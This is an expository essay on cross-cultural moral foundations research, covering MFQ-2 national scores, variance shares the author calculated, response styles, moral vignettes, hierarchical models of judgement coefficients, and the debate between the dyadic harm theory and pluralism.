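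For comparisons across cultures, six separate scores are therefore a better starting point than an individualizing score and a binding score. In Ghana, the individualizing score would average care with equality, but equality is only loosely connected to the other foundations there, and its internal consistency was just .40. Some of the six scores are also more trustworthy than others. Care has strong items that work nearly the same way in all 19 nations, whereas a national difference in purity could come from the wording of an item about temples or medicines.

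## Questionnaires: how the weights are spread between and within nations

Atari and colleagues tested MFQ-2 in a 19-nation survey, and they give the average and standard deviation of each nation's endorsement scores on every foundation. The table shows these figures for six of the nations, on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Foundation | Egypt | Nigeria | Russia | France | New Zealand | Japan |
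|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 (0.60) | 4.32 (0.64) | 3.96 (0.75) | 4.08 (0.68) | 3.84 (0.78) | 3.03 (0.77) |
| Equality | 3.56 (0.94) | 2.90 (1.03) | 3.24 (0.87) | 3.23 (0.92) | 2.61 (1.02) | 2.27 (0.78) |
| Proportionality | 4.37 (0.58) | 4.14 (0.67) | 4.27 (0.48) | 4.12 (0.54) | 3.61 (0.71) | 3.14 (0.73) |
| Loyalty | 4.42 (0.62) | 4.11 (0.74) | 3.87 (0.81) | 3.86 (0.74) | 3.22 (1.00) | 2.66 (0.82) |
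| Authority | 4.18 (0.68) | 4.21 (0.61) | 3.68 (0.76) | 3.88 (0.62) | 3.48 (0.87) | 2.67 (0.66) |
| Purity | 4.19 (0.63) | 3.80 (0.77) | 3.25 (0.80) | 3.09 (0.74) | 2.58 (0.98) | 2.63 (0.69) |

Purity scores range from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, with the other nations spread out between them. On care, Japan is a low outlier, and the other 18 nations all score between 3.62 and 4.38.

### How much of the variation lies between nations

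Atari and colleagues do not report between-nation shares, but their table contains what is needed to calculate them. For purity the calculation goes as follows:

1. Square each nation's standard deviation to get the variance within that nation, and average the 19 results. This gives 0.656.
2. Find the variance of the 19 national averages, which is 0.294.
3. Subtract the part that chance would produce. Averages of about 205 people would differ slightly even if the nations were identical, with a variance of about 0.656 ÷ 205, or 0.003. This leaves 0.291.
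4. Divide by the total: 0.291 ÷ (0.291 + 0.656) = 0.31.

About 31% of the variation in purity scores lies between nations and 69% among people in the same nation. For care, the share between nations is 0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.559), or 14%. The next table gives the shares for all six foundations, with and without Japan. These shares were calculated from rounded figures, and Atari and colleagues did not publish them.

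| Foundation | Between-nation share | Without Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 15% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 19% | 13% |
| Authority | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | 31% | 30% |

Japan, one of 19 nations in the survey, accounts for about half of the between-nation share for care and authority. This makes the exact percentages less trustworthy, but Japan still belongs in the analysis because it is the only East Asian nation surveyed. It might look much less unusual if China, Korea and Vietnam were included. The result for purity barely depends on Japan, but the purity items failed the test for comparing national averages, so some of its 31% between-nation share may come from the items' wording.

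Nineteen nations is also a small sample for estimating a variance. If they were a random sample of nations whose averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the share of variance between nations would run from about 20% to 49% for purity and from 8% to 27% for care. Careless or inconsistent answers lower the estimates a little because they add to the apparent differences within nations. Correcting for them with the published reliabilities raises the share to about 35% for purity and 15% for care.

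Comparing Egypt with New Zealand shows what these shares mean for individuals. The two nations' averages differ by 1.61 points on purity and 0.54 on care. If scores in each nation follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 31% on purity and about 68% on care, where 100% would mean identical curves. A randomly chosen Egyptian would then score higher than a randomly chosen New Zealander about 92% of the time on purity and about 71% on care.

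This pair is close to the extreme. France and Russia, by contrast, differ by only 0.16 points on purity, and their curves overlap by about 90%. Most pairs of nations fall between these two, so nationality is a useful clue to a person's purity score in some comparisons and almost useless in others.

### Strong concerns or high ratings?

Egypt has the highest average of the 19 nations on every foundation except authority, where Nigeria is slightly ahead. Japan has the lowest on every foundation except purity. Egyptians may take all of morality more seriously than the Japanese do, or the pattern may come from a difference in response style, meaning the way people use a rating scale whatever the question. For example, people in some countries may be more reluctant to choose the top answer.

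Answers to candidate MFQ-2 statements in India and the United States contain direct evidence of response styles, because some statements expressed concern for others and some rejected it. In the averages reported in Atari and colleagues' supplement, Indians agreed more than Americans both that "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being" (4.14 against 3.99) and that "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life" (2.55 against 2.12). Americans with high MFQ-1 care scores tended to reject the second statement, with a correlation of −.35. Among Indians the correlation was −.05, so people with high care scores were almost as likely to agree with it as anyone else.

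Agreement with any of the 36 items in the final questionnaire counts as more moral concern. The questionnaire therefore has no pairs of opposed statements that could reveal a habit of agreeing regardless of content. Zakharin and colleagues had the same difficulty with MFQ-1 and called the last factor in their model "general/acquiescence", a name that allows for either general moral concern or a habit of agreeing.

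Researchers often deal with response styles by centring, which means using relative scores. The table shows the effect on four nations, with relative scores again calculated from the published averages.

| Nation | Average of all six | Care: endorsement | Care: relative | Purity: endorsement | Purity: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 4.38 | +0.20 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 4.32 | +0.41 | 3.80 | −0.11 |
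| New Zealand | 3.22 | 3.84 | +0.62 | 2.58 | −0.64 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 3.03 | +0.30 | 2.63 | −0.10 |

Egypt ranks first on care by endorsement score but nearly last by relative score. Its endorsement score for care is 1.35 points higher than Japan's, yet its relative score is slightly lower. Japan has the fifth-lowest endorsement score for purity but the fifth-highest relative score, close to those of Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

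Centring removes the effect of a habit of rating everything highly, but it also removes any real difference in how seriously people take morality overall. It does not correct for a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, which exaggerates the differences between foundations. Relative scores also depend on which foundations the questionnaire includes, so adding liberty would change everyone's relative score for purity. Because each person's relative scores must add up to zero, centring creates negative correlations between them. Six unrelated concerns that vary equally would correlate at −.20 after centring, so relative scores are a poor basis for counting dimensions.

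Centring roughly halves the differences between nations. The standard deviation of the 19 national averages falls from 0.31 to 0.14 for care and from 0.54 to 0.29 for purity. Purity still varies about twice as much as care, so that finding is fairly reliable, though a particular nation's rank is much less so, as Egypt and Japan show. Calculating the between-nation share of variation in relative scores would require individual answers, because the published tables do not show how much these scores vary within a nation.

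### What went wrong with collectivism surveys

Japan's low scores for loyalty and authority are surprising, because scholars of East Asia have long described its societies as collectivist, with strong obligations to the group. Surveys of collectivism have produced similarly surprising results for 30 years. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia and the West. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that one meta-analysis concluded that Japan was less collectivist than the United States.

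Psychologists had offered two explanations, response style and the reference-group effect. The reference-group effect is that people rate themselves against those around them. For example, an American who is close to her family may call herself very family-minded because she is comparing herself with other Americans. Talhelm and colleagues accept that evidence supports both explanations, but think the main mistake was in the old surveys' questions, which mixed general warmth towards other people with specific duties to family and close friends.

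Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, highlights two items from a study that used a scale from 1 to 7. Americans agreed more than Chinese respondents that their relationships matter more than their own accomplishments (4.6 against 3.7), while Chinese respondents agreed more that "Winning is everything" (3.5 against 2.3). Most cultural psychologists had predicted the reverse in both cases.

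Talhelm's team wrote a new scale that covers only duties, such as looking after ageing parents at home, and gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. Africa and South Asia scored highest, according to ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*. East, Southeast and Central Asia came next, and North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The scale produced the ranking the team expected, but this is weak evidence for it because they wanted a scale that would do so. Its links with behaviour are better evidence, since its scores predicted how many people live alone, and whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers, better than the older scales did.

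MFQ-2 may have a similar problem. Its care items are about sympathy for anyone who suffers, which is close to general warmth, while its loyalty score mainly reflects patriotism. The first pool of items included several on loyalty to one's family, but none of them are in the final 36. The closest remaining items are about obeying parents and learning from elders. We don't know whether this gap explains Japan's low loyalty score, but centring could not correct for it, because centring only adjusts answers to the items that were included.

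### Cultural distance and religion

Atari and colleagues used an index of cultural distance from the United States instead of dividing nations into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The index runs from 0 (culturally identical) to 1 (the maximum distance). Among the 14 nations with a figure, distances range from .053 for New Zealand to .234 for Egypt.

People in nations more distant from America scored higher on all six foundations. The correlation was .43 for purity, .25 for loyalty, .18 for proportionality, .16 for care and for equality, and .15 for authority. All but the equality correlation remained statistically significant after correction for six tests. There is no obvious reason to expect distance from America to strengthen every moral concern, so the small correlations could easily come from response style. The purity correlation is too large for that explanation, unless purity items are especially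 prone to response style effects.

These correlations appear to be across individuals, so variation within nations lowers them. Across the 14 national averages, purity and distance correlate at about .8, or .7 without Egypt. In the same data, distance predicts a nation's average purity score well but accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between individuals.

Purity also differs strongly between religious groups, as the averages show.

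| Foundation | Muslims (909) | Christians (1,803) | No religion (815) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.18 | 4.03 | 3.72 |
| Equality | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.81 |
| Proportionality | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.74 |
| Loyalty | 4.16 | 3.85 | 3.19 |
| Authority | 4.03 | 3.95 | 3.26 |
| Purity | 3.94 | 3.21 | 2.45 |

Atari and colleagues report an ω² of .46 for purity. This statistic estimates the share of variation that lies between groups, so religious affiliation would account for almost half of the variation in purity scores. ω² is .24 for loyalty, .22 for authority and below .10 for the other foundations.

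The published averages imply a lower figure, about 29%. Weighted by group size, they give a variance between religions of about 0.27, out of a total variance of about 0.93. A similar check roughly halves the figure for care. The discrepancy probably arises because Atari and colleagues used a test that corrects for groups with unequal spreads. The correction lowers the effective sample size, and using that smaller number in the formula for ω² inflates the result. On the lower estimate, religion accounts for about as much of the variation in purity as nationality does.

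However, religion and nationality overlap heavily. About 760 of the 909 Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so comparing Muslims with others largely means comparing these four countries with the rest.

Atari and colleagues used the six foundation scores to predict how religious people said they were, controlling for nation and religious affiliation. Each additional point on purity was associated with a religiosity rating 0.75 points higher, compared with 0.20 for authority and 0.16 for loyalty. People with higher proportionality scores were less religious. The association with purity is partly due to the scale's wording, since its strongest items are about chastity and virginity, which many religions teach.

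In the same model, religiosity had a standard deviation of 2.16 across religions and 0.36 across nations. The larger spread across religions is unsurprising, because believers call themselves more religious than people without a religion do. It doesn't show that the weights people give the moral foundations also vary more between religions than between nations.

### Men and women, young and old

Sex differences are much smaller than the largest differences between nations. Atari, Lai and Dehghani (2020), in *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries*, analysed MFQ-1 answers from 336,691 people. Women consistently scored higher than men on care, fairness and purity, while differences on loyalty and authority were negligible and varied from country to country. A separate sample of 11,969 people in 19 countries gave largely the same results.

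The pattern changed with MFQ-2. In the 19-nation survey, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on equality and 0.09 higher on purity, and men scored 0.06 to 0.09 higher on proportionality, loyalty and authority. The gap on care was only 0.03 points and could have been due to chance. Atari and colleagues suggest that the MFQ-1 care items had measured nurturing tendencies as well as concern about suffering.

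Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, analysed MFQ-2 answers from about 830 Americans and 1,659 people in the United Kingdom. The gap on care reappeared, with women scoring higher on both care and equality in each country. The gap on purity disappeared, perhaps because MFQ-2 dropped the items about disgust, to which women are on average more sensitive. Of all these results, only women's higher scores on fairness or equality appear in every sample, so claims about sex differences in moral foundations depend a good deal on the questionnaire.

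It is also unclear where men and women differ most. In the 67-country data, sex differences were larger in individualist, Western and gender-equal societies, but in the MFQ-2 survey they were slightly smaller in WEIRD nations. For the MFQ-2 result, Atari and colleagues measured the distance between men's and women's average profiles across all six foundations, then corrected it for unreliable scores and small samples. The corrections lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 standard deviations in France and raised it from 0.56 to 2.13 in Mexico. The 67-country result deserves more trust because the corrections change the MFQ-2 distances this much and that survey has only about 100 men and 100 women per nation.

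Age matters more than sex for some foundations. Zakharin and Bates combined loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality into one binding score, and found that an 80-year-old would be expected to score 0.78 standard deviations higher on it than an 18-year-old. Equality scores were lower among older people, and care scores did not differ by age. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it cannot show whether people change as they get older or whether each generation starts out different.

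### The shape of the distributions

Moral foundation scores often do not follow a bell curve, so averages and standard deviations do not describe them completely. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but a bell curve with Egypt's average and standard deviation for care would put about 15% of Egyptians above 5. The real scores must cluster near the top of the scale, so the overlaps between Egypt and New Zealand are only approximate.

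Zakharin and Bates examined how scores were distributed in their two samples. Care scores bunch near the top, with a long tail of lower scores. Purity scores show nearly the reverse pattern, with the most common scores close to the lowest possible. Equality scores have a broad, flat distribution, especially in the United States, where they are spread more evenly over the scale than in a bell curve.

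Atari and colleagues used answers from India, Iran and the United States to screen the items for bunching at either end of the scale, but scores evidently still bunch. As a result, MFQ-2 cannot distinguish well among very caring people, or among people who are indifferent to purity. The distributions may differ in other nations. Purity scores in Egypt average 4.19, so they probably bunch near the top instead.

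The foundations are also correlated, so six separate distributions do not show how people combine them. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, Skalski‐Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-1 to 927 Canadians. Care and fairness correlated with each other at .58, the three binding foundations correlated with one another at .62 to .67, and care and fairness correlated with the binding foundations at .16 to .28.

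If someone simulated Canadians by drawing each score independently, a quarter of the simulated people would be above average on authority and below average on purity. With the real correlation of .67 between the two, and roughly bell-shaped scores, only about 13% would be. Independent draws produce too many people with unusual combinations of values. The correlations also vary between nations, so the Canadian figures would not be right for Morocco or Japan.

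### Do people fall into moral types?

Latent profile analysis assumes that a population contains a few types of people rather than one continuous spread. It estimates each type's average score on each foundation and how common each type is, then assigns people to the type that best fits their scores. Researchers try different numbers of types and compare how well each version fits the data.

Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues identified three types in Canada. High moralists score high on all five foundations, neutrals score low on all five, and individuators score high on care and fairness but lower on the binding foundations. They also report that a nationally representative study in New Zealand found four types, with "moderates" between the high moralists and the neutrals, and that a study of American students found six.

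Other methods produce different groupings. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* describes a cluster analysis of 3,094 people that included questions on liberty. It found three clusters: one mostly liberal, one in which conservatives were the largest group, and one mostly libertarian, which had the lowest scores on all five foundations. The researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at a diagram of how the groups split. Two types, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, were enough to describe respondents in Türkiye.

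If people came in distinct moral types, these studies should agree more closely on how many there are. High moralists, moderates and neutrals also differ mainly in how high they score, and dividing a continuous scale into high, middle and low would produce the same three groups. Skewed scores can also inflate the number of types, because the analysis may add one to fit a long tail.

The high moralists in Canada also reported more forgiveness of someone who had hurt them. This might show that the type is real, or only that these people tend to choose high ratings, since forgiveness was also measured on a rating scale. Individuators are the best candidate for a distinct type, because their scores differ in pattern and not only in level.

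### Is there a general mathematical form?

Physicists have made the most ambitious attempt to derive the distribution of moral weights from a theory. *Agent-based Social Psychology* (Caticha and Vicente, 2010) and *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues, 2013) give each simulated person five weights, one per foundation. They rescale every set of weights to the same overall length, so a person who scores 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 is treated the same as one who scores 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Like centring, this discards how strongly someone feels about morality in general.

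A person's opinion, *h*, measures how closely their weights line up with the typical moral issue under discussion in their society. It runs from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement). Disagreeing with neighbours is uncomfortable, and for two neighbours *i* and *j* the cost is:

- −*h*ᵢ*h*ⱼ if their opinions have opposite signs
- −*δh*ᵢ*h*ⱼ if their opinions have the same sign

The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much people learn from neighbours who agree with them. At 0 they adjust their weights only in response to neighbours who disagree, and at 1 they learn equally from everyone. People keep changing their weights, mostly in ways that lower the cost but with some randomness, until the society reaches a steady state. The probability of any arrangement of opinions is then proportional to *e*^(−*αC*), where *C* is the total cost and *α* is the strength of social pressure.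 Opinions become less diverse as *δ* increases.

Vicente and colleagues compared this prediction with MFQ-1 answers from 14,250 people, grouped by political affiliation. They report that the prediction fits the data, in which conservatives' opinions vary less than liberals'. But they had no independent way to find the typical moral issue, so they used the average weights of conservative respondents. Conservatives are naturally close to their own average, which may account for part of the result.

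A follow-up, *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?* (2015), matched simulated societies to the same kind of data by varying how much social information their members exchange. Societies with few exchanges resembled conservatives, and those with many resembled liberals. If either learning style or the number of exchanges can reproduce the pattern, we cannot tell from the pattern which one is responsible.

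These models also reduce each person to a single number and do not compare nations. They do not establish a general mathematical form for the distribution of moral weights, and no other study seems to have either. For now, researchers have to describe a population from data, using the averages and spreads of its scores, the correlations between foundations, and the bunching at the ends of the scales.

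### Who answered the questions

About 205 people per nation is enough for a rough national average but not for fine rankings. The margin of error for New Zealand's purity score is about 0.13 points either way. Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Argentina and Japan all score between 2.51 and 2.63, which is too close to rank them.

How researchers recruit people also matters. Zakharin and Bates found average purity scores of 2.26 in the United States and 2.20 in the United Kingdom, lower than in any of the 19 nations. They used a different online recruitment service, so it is hard to tell whether Britons care less about purity than New Zealanders do or whether the service attracts less traditional people.

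The survey languages narrowed the samples further. People in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa answered in English. Those in Belgium and Switzerland answered in French, which left out Belgium's Dutch-speaking majority and Switzerland's German-speaking majority. For Morocco, Atari and colleagues list Spanish, although the main language there is Arabic.

PsyPost (2024) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that their respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online", which could hide some cultural variation. *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 95 countries in which more educated people were culturally closer to the West, while wealth did not have this effect. Online surveys may therefore make nations look more alike than they are. But they also miss much of the variation between social classes, which was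 large among adults in Brazil and Philadelphia, so the true between-nation shares could be higher or lower than the calculated ones.

Better samples may come from the World Values Survey, which has polled many countries over several decades. Atari and Haidt announce in the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* that the British survey has included all of MFQ-2. They give no results and mention no other country that has added the questions. Until several countries have added them, the 19 online samples remain the main basis for comparing nations on all six foundations.

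## Judgement tasks: weights inferred from what people condemn and choose

A questionnaire asks people to describe their own morality, and they may describe it wrongly. Someone can sincerely agree that loyalty matters and still not mind when a colleague mocks their firm in front of a competitor. Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek made this point about the relevance items in 2009, calling the answers "self-theories about moral judgment". General statements are also vague. An item about respect for authority doesn't specify whose authority, so a priest and a trade unionist may have different people in mind.

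In a judgement task, people rate particular acts or choose between particular outcomes. Researchers obtain judgement coefficients by inferring which features of the cases affected the answers.

### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

In 2015 the political scientist Scott Clifford and three colleagues published the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence scenarios. In 116 of them, someone violates one of six foundations (the original five plus liberty). The other 16 describe acts that are odd but not immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Every scenario begins with "You see", so that the reader imagines witnessing a stranger's behaviour.

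Clifford's team wanted each scenario to violate only one foundation, so they left out bosses who hurt their staff, which people in early tests saw as oppression, a violation that falls under the liberty foundation. They left out damage to flags and churches because people may hold these sacred out of loyalty. They also avoided unfairness based on race or sex because reactions to it might reflect political attitudes.

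They then asked 616 Americans aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, to rate how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and to choose the main reason from a list. About 30 people rated each scenario. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least 60% of its raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. Average ratings ranged from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity, and the odd but innocent acts averaged 0.2.

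Another 416 Americans rated all the scenarios for a factor analysis. It suggested nine factors, two of which were too weak to interpret. The table shows how many scenarios belonged to the expected factor, with examples that *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used in Poland.

| Foundation | Example | Scenarios on the expected factor |
|---|---|---|
| Care (emotional harm) | A woman comments aloud on how fat another woman looks | 16 of 16 |
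| Care (physical harm) | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform | 12 of 16 |
| Fairness | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there | 14 of 17 |
| Liberty | A man forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved | 11 of 17 |
| Loyalty | An ambassador jokes abroad about his compatriots' stupidity | 16 of 16 |
| Authority | An employee undermines her boss's ideas in front of others | 17 of 17 |
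| Purity | A morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse | 14 of 17 |

People's verdicts on cases fall into several groups, much as their questionnaire answers do, and the groups resemble the foundations with two exceptions. Care splits into emotional and physical harm, and the physical factor is mostly about animals. It includes all nine scenarios with an animal victim but only three of the seven with a human victim. The liberty factor mainly reflects coercion within families, since scenarios about bosses and teachers hardly belong to it.

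This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the selection rule produced some of the separation. The rule excludes an act that 40% of people condemn as harmful and 40% condemn as impure. Such acts may be common in real life, and the Indian widow who eats fish could well be one of them. The rule also relied on what Americans thought each act violated.

Researchers elsewhere have adapted the vignettes. Marques, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes*, prepared a Portuguese version and tested it in Brazil. The Polish study used only 21 vignettes and changed one. In the original, the American ambassador makes his joke in Great Britain, while in the Polish version the Polish ambassador makes it in Germany. The change keeps the scenario plausible, but mocking Poles in Germany may be a worse betrayal than mocking Americans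 in Britain, given Poland's history with Germany. If Poles rated the joke as more wrong, we couldn't tell whether they cared more about loyalty or were judging a more serious offence.

### How well questionnaire scores predict verdicts

The 416 Americans also completed MFQ-1, so Clifford's team could test whether people's endorsement scores predicted their verdicts. The team used all five scores together to predict each group of verdicts, and the matching foundation's score was always the best predictor. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that foundation, with the same scores on the other four, condemned its violations 0.24 to 0.47 standard deviations more strongly.

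These are moderate relationships. Even at 0.47, the matching score can add at most about 22 percentage points (0.47 squared) to the share of variation that the other four scores explain. Some of the rest is noise in both measures, but the two may also measure partly different things. For example, MFQ-1 fairness is mostly about equality and is higher on the political left, while the fairness vignettes are about cheating and free riding, and verdicts on them had no clear relationship with politics.

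The team also tried a third measure, in which people said how much money they would want for doing something like kicking a dog or renouncing their citizenship. MFQ-1 predicted these answers less well than it predicted verdicts on the vignettes, with figures of only 0.05 to 0.26 for matching foundations. This suggests that what people would do for money is a separate question from what they condemn in others.

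### Estimating one person's coefficients

Each vignette violates one foundation or none, so we can estimate a judgement coefficient by subtraction. In the equation *W* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *e*, every *x* is zero for the odd but innocent acts, so a person's average rating of these acts estimates *a*, and their average rating of the purity vignettes estimates *a* plus the purity coefficient. For the Americans who first rated the vignettes, the average purity coefficient was 2.8 − 0.2, or 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for loyalty.

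Researchers need ratings of innocent acts to distinguish someone who cares about every foundation from someone who rates everything harshly, and the 21 Polish vignettes don't include any such acts.

Real acts often violate several foundations at once. A son who steals from his father, for example, violates fairness, loyalty and authority. To estimate a separate weight for each foundation, researchers use regression, which chooses *a* and the *b*s to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. This works only if the violations occur in different combinations. If the acts in the set always violate loyalty and care together, regression can't separate the two weights.

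Over and Greenberg of Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for reasoning, ran a separate regression for each of 359 Americans in *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*. They used their own list of 38 moral principles instead of the foundations, and wrote 323 scenarios. Each person rated about 130 of the scenarios from 0 to 5. The language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored how far each scenario violated each principle, and a human decided where they disagreed. These scores were the predictors in the regressions.

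Over and Greenberg did not allow negative coefficients, because they thought nobody regards an act as better for being dishonest, for example. Whenever a principle got a negative coefficient for someone, they dropped it and refitted that person's model. They later cut the list to 15 principles, including dishonesty, emotional pain, loyalty, authority and impurity. With these, the model explained 47% of the variation in ratings for the median person. The mean was 38%, so the model fitted some people much worse.

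One of the scenarios was a version of the dog story from Brazil and Philadelphia. Among the 118 people who rated it, the two most common ratings were the highest possible (26%) and the lowest (8%). The average rating was 4.2 among the 45 people with positive coefficients for both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 with zero for both. This comparison is probably somewhat circular, since most people's ratings of the dog story would have helped determine their coefficients.

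More than half of the participants had positive coefficients for eight principles or fewer, and nobody had more than 13. Over and Greenberg conclude that people often rely on fundamentally different principles. They may be right, but their method exaggerates the differences. If someone cares only slightly about a principle, random error will often push the estimate below zero, and the procedure then deletes it. Overlapping principles can also reduce each other's coefficients. Over and Greenberg dropped physical pain from the list partly because few people had a positive coefficient for it. But most Americans presumably object to causing physical pain, so other principles, such as harm to vulnerable people, probably already accounted for that objection.

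### Estimating a person and a group together

A regression on one person's ratings is imprecise unless that person rates a great many cases. Suppose someone's ratings of similar vignettes typically vary by one point around their average. If they rate all 17 purity vignettes and all 16 innocent acts, the standard error of the purity coefficient is about 0.35 points. If they rate only three of each, the standard error is about 0.8 points, which may be as large as the real differences between people.

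A hierarchical model reduces this problem by estimating everyone's coefficients together. It has three levels:

1. Person *i*'s rating of case *j* is *W*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ₁*x*ⱼ₁ + *b*ᵢ₂*x*ⱼ₂ + … + *e*ᵢⱼ, as before.
2. Each person's coefficients come from a distribution for their group, usually a bell curve in several dimensions. It has an average for each foundation, a spread around each average, and a correlation between each pair of foundations.
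3. If there are several groups, such as nations, their averages come in turn from a distribution across all the groups.

The estimate for a person is then a compromise between their own ratings and their group's average. In the simplest case, with a single coefficient:

*estimate* = *k* × *own result* + (1 − *k*) × *group average*

Here *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true coefficients in the group and *s* is the standard error of the person's own result. Suppose that the group's average purity coefficient is 2.6, *τ* is 0.8, and a woman's own ratings give 1.0. If she rated only three vignettes of each kind, *k* is about 0.5 and the estimate is 1.8. If she rated the full set, *k* is about 0.84 and the estimate is 1.3. The model gives her own result less weight when she has rated few vignettes, because more of its difference from the group average is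 likely to be chance.

The model also corrects the estimated spread of the whole group. In this example, separate regressions with three vignettes of each kind would give coefficients with a standard deviation of about 1.1 instead of the true 0.8, because random errors add to the real differences. The third level lets researchers calculate a between-nation share for judgement coefficients. No one seems to have published such shares for all six foundations, so we don't know whether purity would still vary the most between nations if researchers measured it by verdicts.

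Because the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, someone from a small religious minority may look more like the majority than they are. Adding religion as another level would help. A bell curve is also a poor description of a group that divides into two camps, as people seem to do over the dog.

### Does perceived harm explain every verdict?

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) challenges the practice of estimating separate coefficients. It defines harm as the perception that an intentional agent is causing damage to a vulnerable victim. In this theory, people compare an act that breaks a norm with this template, and they condemn it more strongly the closer it matches. Because harm depends on the perception of the person judging, a believer may see damage to a soul where an atheist sees none.

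The most obvious objection comes from Haidt and colleagues' studies of harmless offences, in which people seemed to condemn first and find a victim afterwards. In 2014 Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested this explanation by making some people answer quickly. If people look for victims only after condemning an act, those in a hurry should report fewer. Instead, they were more likely to say that supposedly harmless acts had a victim. This suggests that people see harm quickly and intuitively, although it doesn't show that seeing harm caused them to condemn the act.

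In 2015, Gray and Jared Keeney criticized the scenarios psychologists used to compare harm with impurity. The typical examples of harm were murder and abuse, while the examples of impurity were acts like sex with a dead chicken. Gray and Keeney found that the impure acts in common scenarios were milder and much stranger, and argued that severity and strangeness, rather than purity, explained the supposed differences in how people judged the two domains.

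The criticism that purity scenarios are mild does not apply to the Moral Foundations Vignettes, because Americans rated the purity violations as the most wrong. The criticism that they are strange is harder to dismiss. Although people rated violations of every foundation as fairly uncommon, eating pizza off a corpse is plainly odder than jumping a queue.

Each side accuses the other of misrepresenting the theories. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the dyadic theorists point out that their studies supported dyadic morality even when using the cases and definitions of moral foundations theory. In a reply also published by SPSP, the pluralists accuse them of a "bait-and-switch". They say the studies support only the weak claim that harm is central to moral judgement if "harm" covers any personal, group, institutional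 or spiritual offence. They say Gray and his colleagues then present this as proof of a much stronger claim, that every moral concern reduces to harm and every verdict comes from one process. The pluralists also complain that Gray's team tested a caricature of their theory, with five sealed-off mental modules that the pluralists had never proposed.

I think the pluralists are right about the gap between the two claims, but they need evidence that purity works differently from harm. Rottman and Young (2019) provide some. They varied how often people committed an offence and how large it was. Verdicts on harmful acts depended heavily on both, while verdicts on impure acts changed relatively little. A later experiment tested whether the strangeness of impure acts was responsible, by including acts that were both harmful and strange. Verdicts on these depended on the size of the offence, as they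 did for ordinary harm, so strangeness does not explain the difference.

These experiments also matter for judgement coefficients. For care, the *x* in the equation should record how much harm an act does, but for purity a yes or no may work nearly as well as a measure of degree.

In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) moved partway towards the opposing view. They gave volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and asked them to judge everyday wrongs such as lying and purity violations such as incest. Perceived harm predicted condemnation in both. Disgust ratings also predicted condemnation, especially for the purity violations. If disgust adds something beyond perceived harm, then perceived harm is not the only influence on moral judgement, even if it influences judgements of every kind of wrong.

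The argument has since turned to definitions. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues question whether purity is a coherent concept. Some psychologists share this doubt but do not accept harm as the replacement, and suggest that morality may consist of a very large number of overlapping rules. In 2023 Audun Dahl questioned the dyadic theory's own definitions, with examples of people who judge an act immoral without perceiving harm in it. Schein and Gray's broad definition of harm avoids many such examples by letting each person decide what counts as harm. But the broader the definition, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against the theory.

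The two theories can be written in the same equation by adding perceived harm, *H*:

*W* = *a* + *cH* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅ + *e*

Dyadic morality implies that every *b* is then zero, while pluralism implies that some are not. Suppose the dyadic theorists are right and each point of perceived harm adds 1.5 points to everyone's rating. A devout woman sees two points of harm in an impure act, and her secular neighbour sees none. She will rate it three points worse than he does, although they give harm the same weight. If a researcher leaves *H* out, the researcher will estimate a purity coefficient of 3 for her and zero for him.

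If dyadic morality is true, those coefficients would be the wrong explanation of why she condemns the act, but they would still predict her verdicts on similar acts and so help describe how people differ. The explanation matters more for predicting when people will change their minds. Evidence that nobody suffers should soften her verdict if she condemns the act because she perceives harm, but it should make little difference if she condemns impurity for its own sake.

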